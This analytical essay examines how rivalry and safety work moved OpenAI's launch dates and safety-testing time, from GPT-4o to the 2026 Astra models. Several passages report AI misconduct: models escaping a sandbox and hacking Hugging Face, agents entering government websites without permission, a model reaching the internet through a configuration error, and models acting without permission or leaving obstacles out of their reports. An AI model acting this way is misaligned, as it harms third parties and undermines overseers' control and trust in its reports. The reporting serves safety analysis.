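Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before a heavy news day. When the following day had four more minutes of other news, the chance of a deadly attack was three percentage points higher. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

A correlation like this could still have been an accident, so Durante and Zhuravskaya checked several things that should be true only if the timing was deliberate:

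- **Freedom to wait.** The pattern appeared in the calmer years after February 2005. It was too weak to detect during the Second Intifada, when constant fighting left little room to choose a day.
- **Something to gain.** It appeared for operations that killed people, but not for those that caused no deaths and would have drawn less criticism.
- **Foresight.** Nobody can schedule an attack around an earthquake. On heavy news days that didn't follow an Israeli attack, 46% of headlines contained words suggesting disasters. On those that did, only 12% did.

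They also explained why the effect came a day early. Reports on the day after an attack were more likely to include funerals and interviews with victims' families, so the army had more reason to avoid attention then. The FREE Policy Brief (2017) on the research adds direct evidence of intent, quoting an officer who said that the army schedules helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph.

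An AI company wants attention, so it would time a launch to draw the audience away from a big event rather than to go unnoticed during it. The method still works with the direction reversed.

### Applying the test to AI launches

A researcher could start with events that companies announce months ahead, such as Google I/O, and count rivals' launches in the week before and the week after each one. Conference season, new chips and investor deadlines should raise both counts about equally. Pre-emption should raise only the count before the event, while launches made in response to the event would raise the count after it.

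To find out how large a surplus of launches before events chance could produce, a researcher would move each company's launches to random dates thousands of times, keeping each launch on the same weekday and in the same quarter. If the real surplus is larger than in 95% of these shuffles, chance is a poor explanation.

A weakness of shuffling is that it destroys the normal spacing between a company's own launches. Andrews and Farboodi faced a related problem in their bond study. When they shuffled launch dates, they assumed that companies don't hurry a release because a rival has just made one, so they added a second test that kept the launch dates as they were and slid the bond data forward or back in time. A similar test would work here. Sliding OpenAI's whole sequence of launches by several weeks would preserve its spacing while breaking any link to the events.

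The checks on deliberate timing also apply here. There should be no surplus of rival launches before a surprise release like DeepSeek's in January 2025, since rivals couldn't have planned around it. Small feature updates, and launches by a company that has only just finished its model and can't wait, should show less of a pattern than flagship models.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI launches. Andrews and Farboodi come closest, but they used conference dates only to check that their bond results didn't come from other events. They noticed no especially strong link between those dates and the launches.

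Their dates allow a first test. In the weeks before the four I/O conferences from 2023 to 2026, the only major rival launch in their list or Evertune's was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two rivals had major launches in the weeks after, xAI with Grok 1.5 in 2024 and Anthropic with Claude 4 in 2025. The lists therefore contain only one example of OpenAI launching just before I/O, which is not enough to establish a habit.

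Across all 18 conferences from 2023 to 2025, one launch came in the seven days before a conference closed and six came in the seven days after. This looks like companies avoiding conferences or waiting for them to finish, but the difference mostly disappears when the window before closing is extended to ten days, which raises its count from one launch date to four. Andrews and Farboodi give only closing dates, and some of these conferences run for several days, so much of the seven days before closing falls during the event itself.

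A proper test needs far more events. By SwiftAlerts' count, Anthropic and OpenAI together made about one major release every five weeks in the year to mid-2026. If counter-programming doubled that rate in the week before a rival's event, 30 events would be expected to yield 12 launches in the week before and six in the week after. But if launches were equally likely to fall in either week, chance would produce a surplus that large about 12% of the time. With 60 events, the expected counts would be 24 and 12, and that probability would fall to about 3%. At six conferences a year, collecting 60 events would take ten years. Counting smaller releases would cut that to about two and a half years, but companies have the least reason to time those around a rival's event.

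## What moves a launch date earlier or later

Collecting enough launches for a statistical test would take years, but a single launch can be informative if someone outside the company learned the planned date. Comparing the planned and actual dates shows how far the launch moved and in which direction, which the gap between two companies' launches can't show. For instance, OpenAI released o3-mini less than two weeks after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but the gap would be the same whether OpenAI hurried o3-mini out or had been about to release it anyway.

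The evidence is better for three later OpenAI models. Reporters heard that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 to an earlier date, known as a pull-forward. OpenAI itself said it had delayed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

### GPT-5.2 and the code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and immediately put it into its search engine and many other products. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", which meant moving people and computing power onto improving ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), drawing on a report in The Information, reports that Altman also told staff a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

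That same week, Warren gave a more precise account in The Verge article *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week*. Warren's sources said that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch up to Tuesday 9 December because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on Thursday 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the release so that they could improve the model further (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). Of the three kinds of readiness, they seem to have been worried about capability rather than safety.

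"Later in December" could mean any day up to the 31st, so OpenAI brought the launch forward by 1 to 20 days. The upper end is unlikely because launches usually slow down over the holidays. If OpenAI was aiming for the last full working week before Christmas, 15 to 19 December, the launch moved forward by 4 to 8 days.

The launch also slipped two days, from the 9th to the 11th. Warren had warned that this might happen, since OpenAI often moves its planned dates because of development problems, server shortages, or rivals' announcements and leaks. Any of these could explain the delay.

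Under the code red, OpenAI postponed its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and several other projects to free staff and computing power. GPT-5.2 also launched without a new image generator, although Altman had reportedly made image generation a priority in the memo. OpenAI was reportedly planning a model with better images for January. Google's launch therefore seems to have moved one of OpenAI's launches earlier and others later.

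### OpenAI's explanation

On launch day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Other executives said customers, including the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had been testing it for "several weeks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that OpenAI must therefore have completed the model before Altman declared the code red.

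Simo's account and that of Warren's sources can both be right. Altman's memo declaring the code red also promised the model for the following week, so OpenAI had already chosen the week by then. But Google had released Gemini 3 thirteen days before the memo, long enough for OpenAI to move a launch. If OpenAI changed the date during that time, it did so because of competitors, not the code red.

Simo also said that people shouldn't see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. That is surely true of the model itself but less convincing about its release date. Simo knew the plans but had an obvious reason to play down the pressure from Google. Warren's anonymous sources named the right week in advance, which shows that they knew the new date but not that they were right about the old one. GPT-5.2 therefore belongs on the reported-motive rung, and the evidence for its motive is better than the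 evidence for the motive behind the hour of the February 2026 launches.

Most of this fits the view that rivalry affects only which day a company launches a model that is ready. Customers already had a nearly finished model, and a competitor's launch moved the date by about a week. There may also have been less safety work to do than for an entirely new model, since OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The employees' request for more time fits this view less well, because they apparently thought the model wasn't ready to launch.

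Simo's "many months" also leaves open whether rivalry had been shortening OpenAI's development all year. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, only 29 days before GPT-5.2.

Google had already launched, so racing explains why OpenAI moved its launch earlier only if OpenAI expected its losses to Google to keep growing. Some evidence suggests it did. Bellan reported that the memo came as ChatGPT's traffic was falling and OpenAI worried about losing customers to Google. OpenAI also hoped to raise another $100 billion, according to Goldman, and investors would have noticed if it fell behind.

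### GPT-6 Astra and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models OpenAI intended to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Work on customer products continued.

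The largest training runs were on hold for longer. They were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August. The two-week pause was over by 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August. If the large run stopped at the same time, it was idle for at least 24 days. OpenAI said the runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so that delay would have affected launches later in the autumn more than the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

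OpenAI wrote on 1 September that over "the past several weeks" it had put off parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It gave no original launch date, but "several weeks" usually means at least three, so a fair guess is that the launch on 3 September came 20 to 40 days late.

Astra was much harder to misuse at release than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. When OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These figures suggest that there was useful safety work to spend time on, but they don't measure what the delay achieved, because some of the improvement must have come from work that began long before August.

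OpenAI's new monitoring could delay later models as well. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the training it covers, so a four-week run on the same chips would take 5.6 days longer. Five such runs a year, one for each release at the autumn's pace, would add 28 days, twice the length of the August pause. OpenAI can avoid the delay by using more chips, and it probably will for its most important runs.

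The monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. These short pauses may never become public, even if they add up to several days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026, the day before its yearly developer conference, DevDay, that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released that month. It had planned to launch Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

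*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes an interview in which Jain gave The Wall Street Journal more detail. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model sticks to what people want from it. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The Chinese technology site Huxiu described the two failures a little differently. Its article *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users clearly what it had done. The accounts agree about authorisation, and poor reporting may have been one of the problems the alignment tests found.

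In the same account, Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was much better at many complex reasoning tasks. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can tell which kind of readiness came last. The model was capable enough to sell, but its safety results held back its release.

But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the Tuesday. Even a company with low standards would have been embarrassed to launch another model that tended to exceed its authorisation. 梁 cited bank analysts who considered the delay good business, because a data leak could lead to claims from customers and penalties from regulators. OpenAI's stated reason may well be the true one, but the delay doesn't show how much business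 it would give up for safety, since launching on time might have cost it more than waiting.

OpenAI had paused training again after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. But it didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Measuring the pause up to that announcement would give 33 days instead of 11.

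### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Customers who had been due a new flagship model in October got one 17 to 47 days late.

Part of the schedule in between is public because SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, published the dates of its work. They come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), except for the two launches:

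- **26 October:** OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **30 October:** SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions as candidates for launch.
- **9 November:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The preliminary findings included a serious weakness. DNA synthesis companies screen the sequences customers order, and SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade this screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests, although previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused every request. The versions with full protections had blocked the requests throughout.

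These dates help answer whether OpenAI was holding a finished model for a good launch day, which the Codex leaks left open. The model worked at the end of October but wasn't ready. SecureBio had reported the weakness only the day before the first sightings, and the launch candidates came a week later.

The dates also make the November launch look less like a response to Anthropic. OpenAI had sent the model out for testing two weeks before Fable 5.2 appeared and had launch candidates three days before. The final report arrived on a Friday, and OpenAI launched the following Tuesday. If OpenAI was waiting for that report, Fable 5.2 can hardly have moved the launch. Otherwise, OpenAI could have launched any time after 6 November, and a rival might have influenced which day it chose.

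OpenAI kept working on GPT-6.2 until shortly before launch. Some early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. Such late changes could mean that OpenAI was hurrying, or simply that its engineers kept working until they had to stop, but in either case OpenAI wasn't holding back a finished model.

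It isn't clear that OpenAI fully fixed what had held GPT-6.1 Astra back. Mowshowitz noted from OpenAI's safety document that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That sounds a lot like one of the two faults in Huxiu's account. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to a level it could accept, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed in a worse way. Finding out would require comparing its scores with those of the GPT-6.2 models on the same tests.

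### How far each date moved

The table shows the move to an earlier launch date alongside the delays. The two pauses are listed separately because their lengths are how long training stopped, and a company can sometimes make up that time before the launch.

| What moved | Planned | Actual | Size in days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Later in December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 1–20 earlier, probably 4–8 | Pressure from competitors, according to unnamed sources |
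| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier in summer 2026, according to rumours | 3 September 2026, for selected organisations | Perhaps 20–40 later | Extra safety work |
| The next Astra | October 2026, as GPT-6.1 | 17 November 2026, as GPT-6.2 | 17–47 later | GPT-6.1 missed safety standards |
| Training, August 2026 | No pause | Two-week pause, longer for the largest runs | 14, or at least 24 for one large run | Security and alignment work after the Hugging Face hack |
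| Training, September 2026 | No pause | Paused 20 September to 1 October | 11 | A model got onto the internet |

Safety problems affected the launch dates of OpenAI's recent flagships more than rivalry did. The safety delays were probably at least three times as long as the time by which rivalry moved a launch earlier. This may not be true of a new kind of product. ChatGPT's launch date in 2022 shifted more than any of these, coming at least 90 days before the date OpenAI had considered.

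Comparing the sizes of date shifts is more useful than counting them, because companies don't disclose earlier and later launches equally. A company that delays a model for safety can say so and look responsible, but one that hurries a model to beat a rival has every reason to keep quiet, and the public hears about it only if an employee talks. There may have been many more launches moved up by a week than anybody knows about. Delays for less flattering reasons, such as poor performance or too few servers, probably stay private too.

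A long delay is also easier to notice than a slightly early launch. Customers expecting a model in October will ask where it is in November, but they are unlikely to complain if it arrives a week early.

### Whether companies delay when rivals are close behind

Both of OpenAI's 2026 launch delays happened while Anthropic was competing hard. On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release timelines while both prepared to go public. Anthropic then launched Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

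A safety delay also moved a launch in the autumn, when OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Reece thought the delay would disappoint customers who had been tempted by the price and quality of Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI had kept to October, its new flagship would have come out between 9 and 39 days before Fable 5.2, but it came out eight days after. Because the safety delay partly explains that timing, the eight-day gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI was making a quick reply to Anthropic.

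This is evidence against the strongest version of the racing view, in which a company can't delay a launch while a rival is close to launching. But rivals may still shorten delays. By 2026 some competitor was nearly always about to launch, so every delay that year happened under that pressure. OpenAI might have waited twice as long without it.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic and Google were each holding back a chatbot. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about a year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that its chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out, and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later, as Goldman reported. Those waits lasted months, while the delays of 2026 lasted weeks, as one would expect if competition shortens delays.

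Faster releases could produce the same difference. A company that releases a flagship every ten weeks will usually have a better model before a delay reaches three months, and dropping the late model then makes more sense than releasing it. This may be why Gangwar described GPT-6.1 Astra as cancelled and NPR described it as delayed. The model did not launch in October, and its successor took its place.

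Competition for researchers can also give a company a reason to wait. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already gone, including the head of safety systems. A company that never pauses risks losing researchers to a rival if they care about safety and can easily find another job. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last and how thorough they are.

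In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its rules that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. It added that it wouldn't do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. A rival's launch could then bring a release forward without anyone skipping a test, because the model would have a lower standard to meet. When OpenAI explained GPT-6 Astra's release, it didn't mention this provision and said the model's safeguards were sufficient under its existing rules.

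### What a substitute product saves

OpenAI had other products to launch at DevDay without GPT-6.1 Astra. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, in its work and coding products, but not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced Dots, an AI agent that keeps working while the user is offline.

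A substitute can change the decision to delay. Suppose another week of repairs is worth *g* to a company, and each week without the new model costs it *w* in lost customers. If a substitute persuades a share *s* of those customers to stay, the company should keep working on the model when

*g* > (1 − *s*) × *w*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a week of repairs is worth $10 million to a company and a week without the model costs it $20 million. If the company has nothing else to offer, it releases the unfinished model. If it has a substitute that keeps 60% of the customers who would have left, the weekly cost of waiting falls to $8 million, so it waits. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the substitute keeps more than half of those customers.

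GPT-6.1 Sol probably helped OpenAI keep some customers who wanted similar quality for less money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be better, so customers who wanted a more capable model got nothing new until 17 November.

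The low price had a cost for OpenAI too. A customer who switched from Astra to Sol would have to use five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. When customers who would have stayed with Astra anyway moved to Sol, they reduced the benefit of keeping customers who would otherwise have left.

梁 wrote that people saw GPT-6.1 Sol as an emergency public relations move. If OpenAI found Astra's problems only shortly before DevDay, it can't have built GPT-6.1 Sol in response to Astra's delay. It had promised more than 20 launches for the conference, and GPT-6.1 Sol was presumably one of them. Oddly, though, GPT-6 Sol had come out only the week before. OpenAI may have brought the newer version forward to fill the gap, or planned from the start to show it at the conference.

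A company can also soften a delay by releasing part of a product, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.3 in September. OpenAI similarly limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, but it had already held back the whole model for several weeks and named no substitute for customers to use in the meantime.

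## Whether an earlier date cuts into safety testing

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to do more safety work. With GPT-4o, in May 2024, it kept the launch date, which was the day before Google I/O, and fitted the safety testing in beforehand. The tests for catastrophic risks took about a week. GPT-4o is therefore the main example supporting the claim that a rival's event can lead a company to cut back a model's safety testing.

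The claim needs four links:

1. **A planned period.** The developer meant to test for a certain time.
2. **A moved date.** The rival's event made the launch earlier than it would otherwise have been.
3. **A shorter actual period.** The lost days came out of testing.
4. **A missed problem.** More time would have found a fault that mattered.

In the Alder and Birch example, the third link fails if Alder launched nine days earlier by cutting only idle time. If Alder cut four days of testing, the fourth link can still fail, because there may have been no problems left to find.

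Testing time can also shrink when the launch date stays the same. Testers work between receiving the finished model and the launch, so if Alder's engineers deliver the model nine days late and Alder keeps its date, the testers lose nine days. Normally a company would delay the launch if the model was late. If it keeps the date because of a rival's event, that is also release racing, since it would have launched later without the rival.

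### What OpenAI has admitted

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the rules it had recently adopted for catastrophic risks. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the evaluations took place in a single week, citing an anonymous representative of the team that runs the framework's tests. The representative called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests.

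The team had expected the problem. In April, the representative spoke to OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

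The best point in OpenAI's favour is that it had a tested earlier version to fall back on, so a bad result would not have forced it to choose between cancelling the event and ignoring the result. Testers may also have spent most of the final week checking what had changed since that version. But a fallback helps only if testers recognise a problem before launch day, and the people reviewing the results were also short of time.

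The April conversation also shows that the team knew about the May launch by the end of April at the latest, so it had between 13 and 42 days' notice. The team was still waiting for the final model during the dry runs, which suggests that the model's late arrival reduced the time for testing at least as much as any change to the launch date did.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams and OpenAI would allow more time in future. The representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again," and was rethinking its whole approach.

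### What insiders told reporters

Three people familiar with the testing told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and that the company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. One complained that OpenAI had arranged the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Employees also complained about having a single week for testing, although they expected the model to pass.

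The party adds little evidence, because companies book parties in advance and the fallback plan already shows that OpenAI had fixed the date before it had the results. The complaints matter more because they came from people who weren't worried about this particular model. They seem to have objected to OpenAI treating its new safety process as a formality.

In late September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it had not tested the model enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024). Days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays confirmed parts of that account with several sources of their own (*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, 2024). One source said the safety assessment took nine days, not seven, and that staff worked more than 20 hours a day to finish it.

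Someone who works 20 hours a day for nine days works 180 hours, about as many as in 22 eight-hour days. Long shifts can therefore make up some of the lost time for tests that mainly need labour. They help less with tests that need reflection, and exhausted people make mistakes.

The sources also said that OpenAI knew Google planned to present new AI features at I/O and tease a model with abilities like GPT-4o's, and that OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to take attention away from Google. This moves GPT-4o up from the known-date rung to the reported-motive rung on the ladder of evidence.

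One source told Kahn and colleagues that safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. This suggests that OpenAI might have granted a delay if not for Google's event.

OpenAI denied this account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's description of the week. If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI could have waited until testing no longer felt squeezed. It might have had another reason to keep the date, such as plans for the livestream, but it didn't give one.

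### What OpenAI's own record adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, 87 days after the launch, describes testing that lasted much longer than one week. More than 100 outside testers tried to make the model misbehave, in four phases between early March and late June. OpenAI also tested for catastrophic risks throughout development, with a "final sweep" before launch.

About ten weeks of the outside testing came before 13 May and about six weeks after. Most of it concerned the voice feature, which OpenAI had announced in May but had not yet released. The time pressure therefore affected testing of the text and image model that customers received first, but not of the voice feature, the most novel part of GPT-4o.

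Some of the checks on that model came after its text version was public, when OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research. METR gave the model 86 multi-step tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model could scheme against the people overseeing it and thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. Both results were reassuring, but they came too late to affect the decision to launch. It isn't known whether OpenAI had planned to get them before launch.

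Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not finished or verified its own tests by launch day either, and launched on a preliminary finding that the model was safe. Holding back unfinished features would be expected if rivalry affects only the launch date, but launching on preliminary test results fits better with the view that rivalry shortens the work done before launch.

### What the lawsuits allege

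On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their son, who had used ChatGPT. The original *Complaint* (2025) already alleged, in the Los Angeles Times's (2025) summary, that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google.

The fullest version is in the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, who allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. They allege that when Altman learned of Google's plans, he "moved up the launch to May 13—one day before Google's event". To meet the new date, they say, OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports".

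The plaintiffs have no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's planning, so they make these allegations "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for things a party thinks are true but didn't witness. The press reports support the claim of a hurried week of testing. But neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues mentioned months of planned testing or a launch date later in the year, and both details would be needed to show that OpenAI cut a large amount of testing.

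"Later that year" could mean any date up to 31 December, 232 days after the actual launch. If OpenAI had planned an autumn launch, it could have brought the date forward by more than it did for ChatGPT, which it launched at least three months early. A smaller move seems more likely, because outside testing began in early March and the team was preparing for a May launch by April. OpenAI may have planned to launch text and voice together after the voice tests ended, which would put the original date in July or later, but that is only a guess.

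The lawyers also allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time to look for ways to misuse the model. In Kahn and colleagues' account, Murati refused the request. Both could be true if Altman had set the date and Murati was enforcing it, but the allegation goes further than the published reporting.

Other parts of the case concern OpenAI in general more than this launch. The complaint quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but Saunders had resigned in February 2024, before the tests. It also links the launch to the resignation the next day of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but according to the Post, he had been absent from the company since the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. The family's lawyers expect to submit evidence that the safety team objected to the release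 and that Sutskever quit over it, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law, a legal group involved in several of the cases. The evidence about Sutskever, if they have it, would carry far more weight than the date of his resignation.

Later plaintiffs repeat the claim almost word for word. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and its *Complaint* on behalf of Kristie Carrier both accuse Altman of overruling the safety team and cutting months of testing to one week. Both support their opening accounts of the launch with the Post's 2024 quotation about the party. Because the lawsuits share this allegation and quotation, they count as one source.

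OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025 and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI and Altman issued a general denial, which in California disputes every allegation at once. The denial therefore covers the claim about the launch date but doesn't give OpenAI's version of events. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

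A court has since brought a number of these cases together in one California proceeding, according to OpenAI, but that doesn't establish whether Altman moved the date. An internal launch plan from March 2024 could, particularly if it gave both the intended launch date and the number of weeks set aside for testing.

### Would more time have found anything?

The benefit of a longer test depends on how hard a fault is to find. Suppose testers take *m* days on average to find a fault, and their chance of finding it each day stays the same until they do. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). The table compares one week with 60 days.

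| Average time to find the fault | Found within 7 days | Found within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 10 days | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 60 days | 11% | 63% |
| Never, because the tests don't cover it | 0% | 0% |

A short test catches obvious faults but misses many that take longer to find. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months. Longer testing helps only if it includes tests that can reveal such faults.

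If safety testing of GPT-4o missed a problem, the most likely one is persuasion, the model's ability to change people's opinions. OpenAI rated this risk "medium" at launch, but a source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that it might be "high". OpenAI had pledged not to release a model above "medium" until it had reduced the risk, so the same finding before launch could have blocked the release.

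OpenAI blamed the higher ratings on a flaw in the later tests. Its published figures put the model barely inside the medium band. Text from GPT-4o was no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, though it did better in three of 12 comparisons. That is far from a "high" result, so one of the two measurements was probably badly wrong, and outsiders can't tell which. Even a false alarm would have taken time to investigate. By launching first, OpenAI didn't have to resolve the disagreement before its event.

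The Raines' lawyers point to a different gap. They infer from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company had scored GPT-4o mainly on single questions. GPT-4o got 100% on one self-harm category that way, but only 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations. This is a serious weakness in the method, and two more months of single questions would have produced the same perfect score. More time might have led somebody to design a better test, since the outside testers were already holding long conversations with the voice version.

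The lawyers also argue that the rush left OpenAI with contradictory written rules for how the model should behave. In the same complaint, they call the most important change to those rules intentional. If it was, a later launch would not have prevented it.

A company can weaken its safety testing by cutting staff or testing for the wrong things, even if it keeps to its planned schedule. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively, then withdrew it after users quickly noticed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's review concluded it should test for such personality problems as it would for any safety risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI had substantially reduced its AI safety workforce in the preceding year.

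### Which links GPT-4o supplies

| Link | What the record contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planned period | OpenAI's representative called the timing squeezed. The lawsuits refer to months of planned testing | Length alleged, not established |
| Moved date | Insiders say Google's event set the date and that Murati refused a delay. The lawsuits say Altman moved the launch from later in the year | Refused delay reported; move alleged |
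| Shorter actual period | One week according to OpenAI's representative, nine days according to an insider | Length admitted; size of the cut unknown |
| Missed problem | A researcher's "high" result for persuasion, which OpenAI attributes to a faulty test | Disputed |

The planned testing period is unknown, so nobody can say how many days OpenAI cut, and this weakens the rest of the argument. There was also no established norm to compare with, since GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the new process. The pleas for more time make it likely that testers lost some time, but it could have been several days or several months.

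### From months to days

GPT-4o's one week of safety testing would be weaker evidence that an earlier launch date cuts into testing if OpenAI's testing periods were shrinking anyway. On 11 April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days with o3, a reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved complained that tests were less thorough and resources too few. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester who called the change "reckless".

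All these articles rely on the same Financial Times report, but that report had a fairly broad set of sources. TechBriefly counts eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers. Their complaints came about nine months after OpenAI promised more time for testing.

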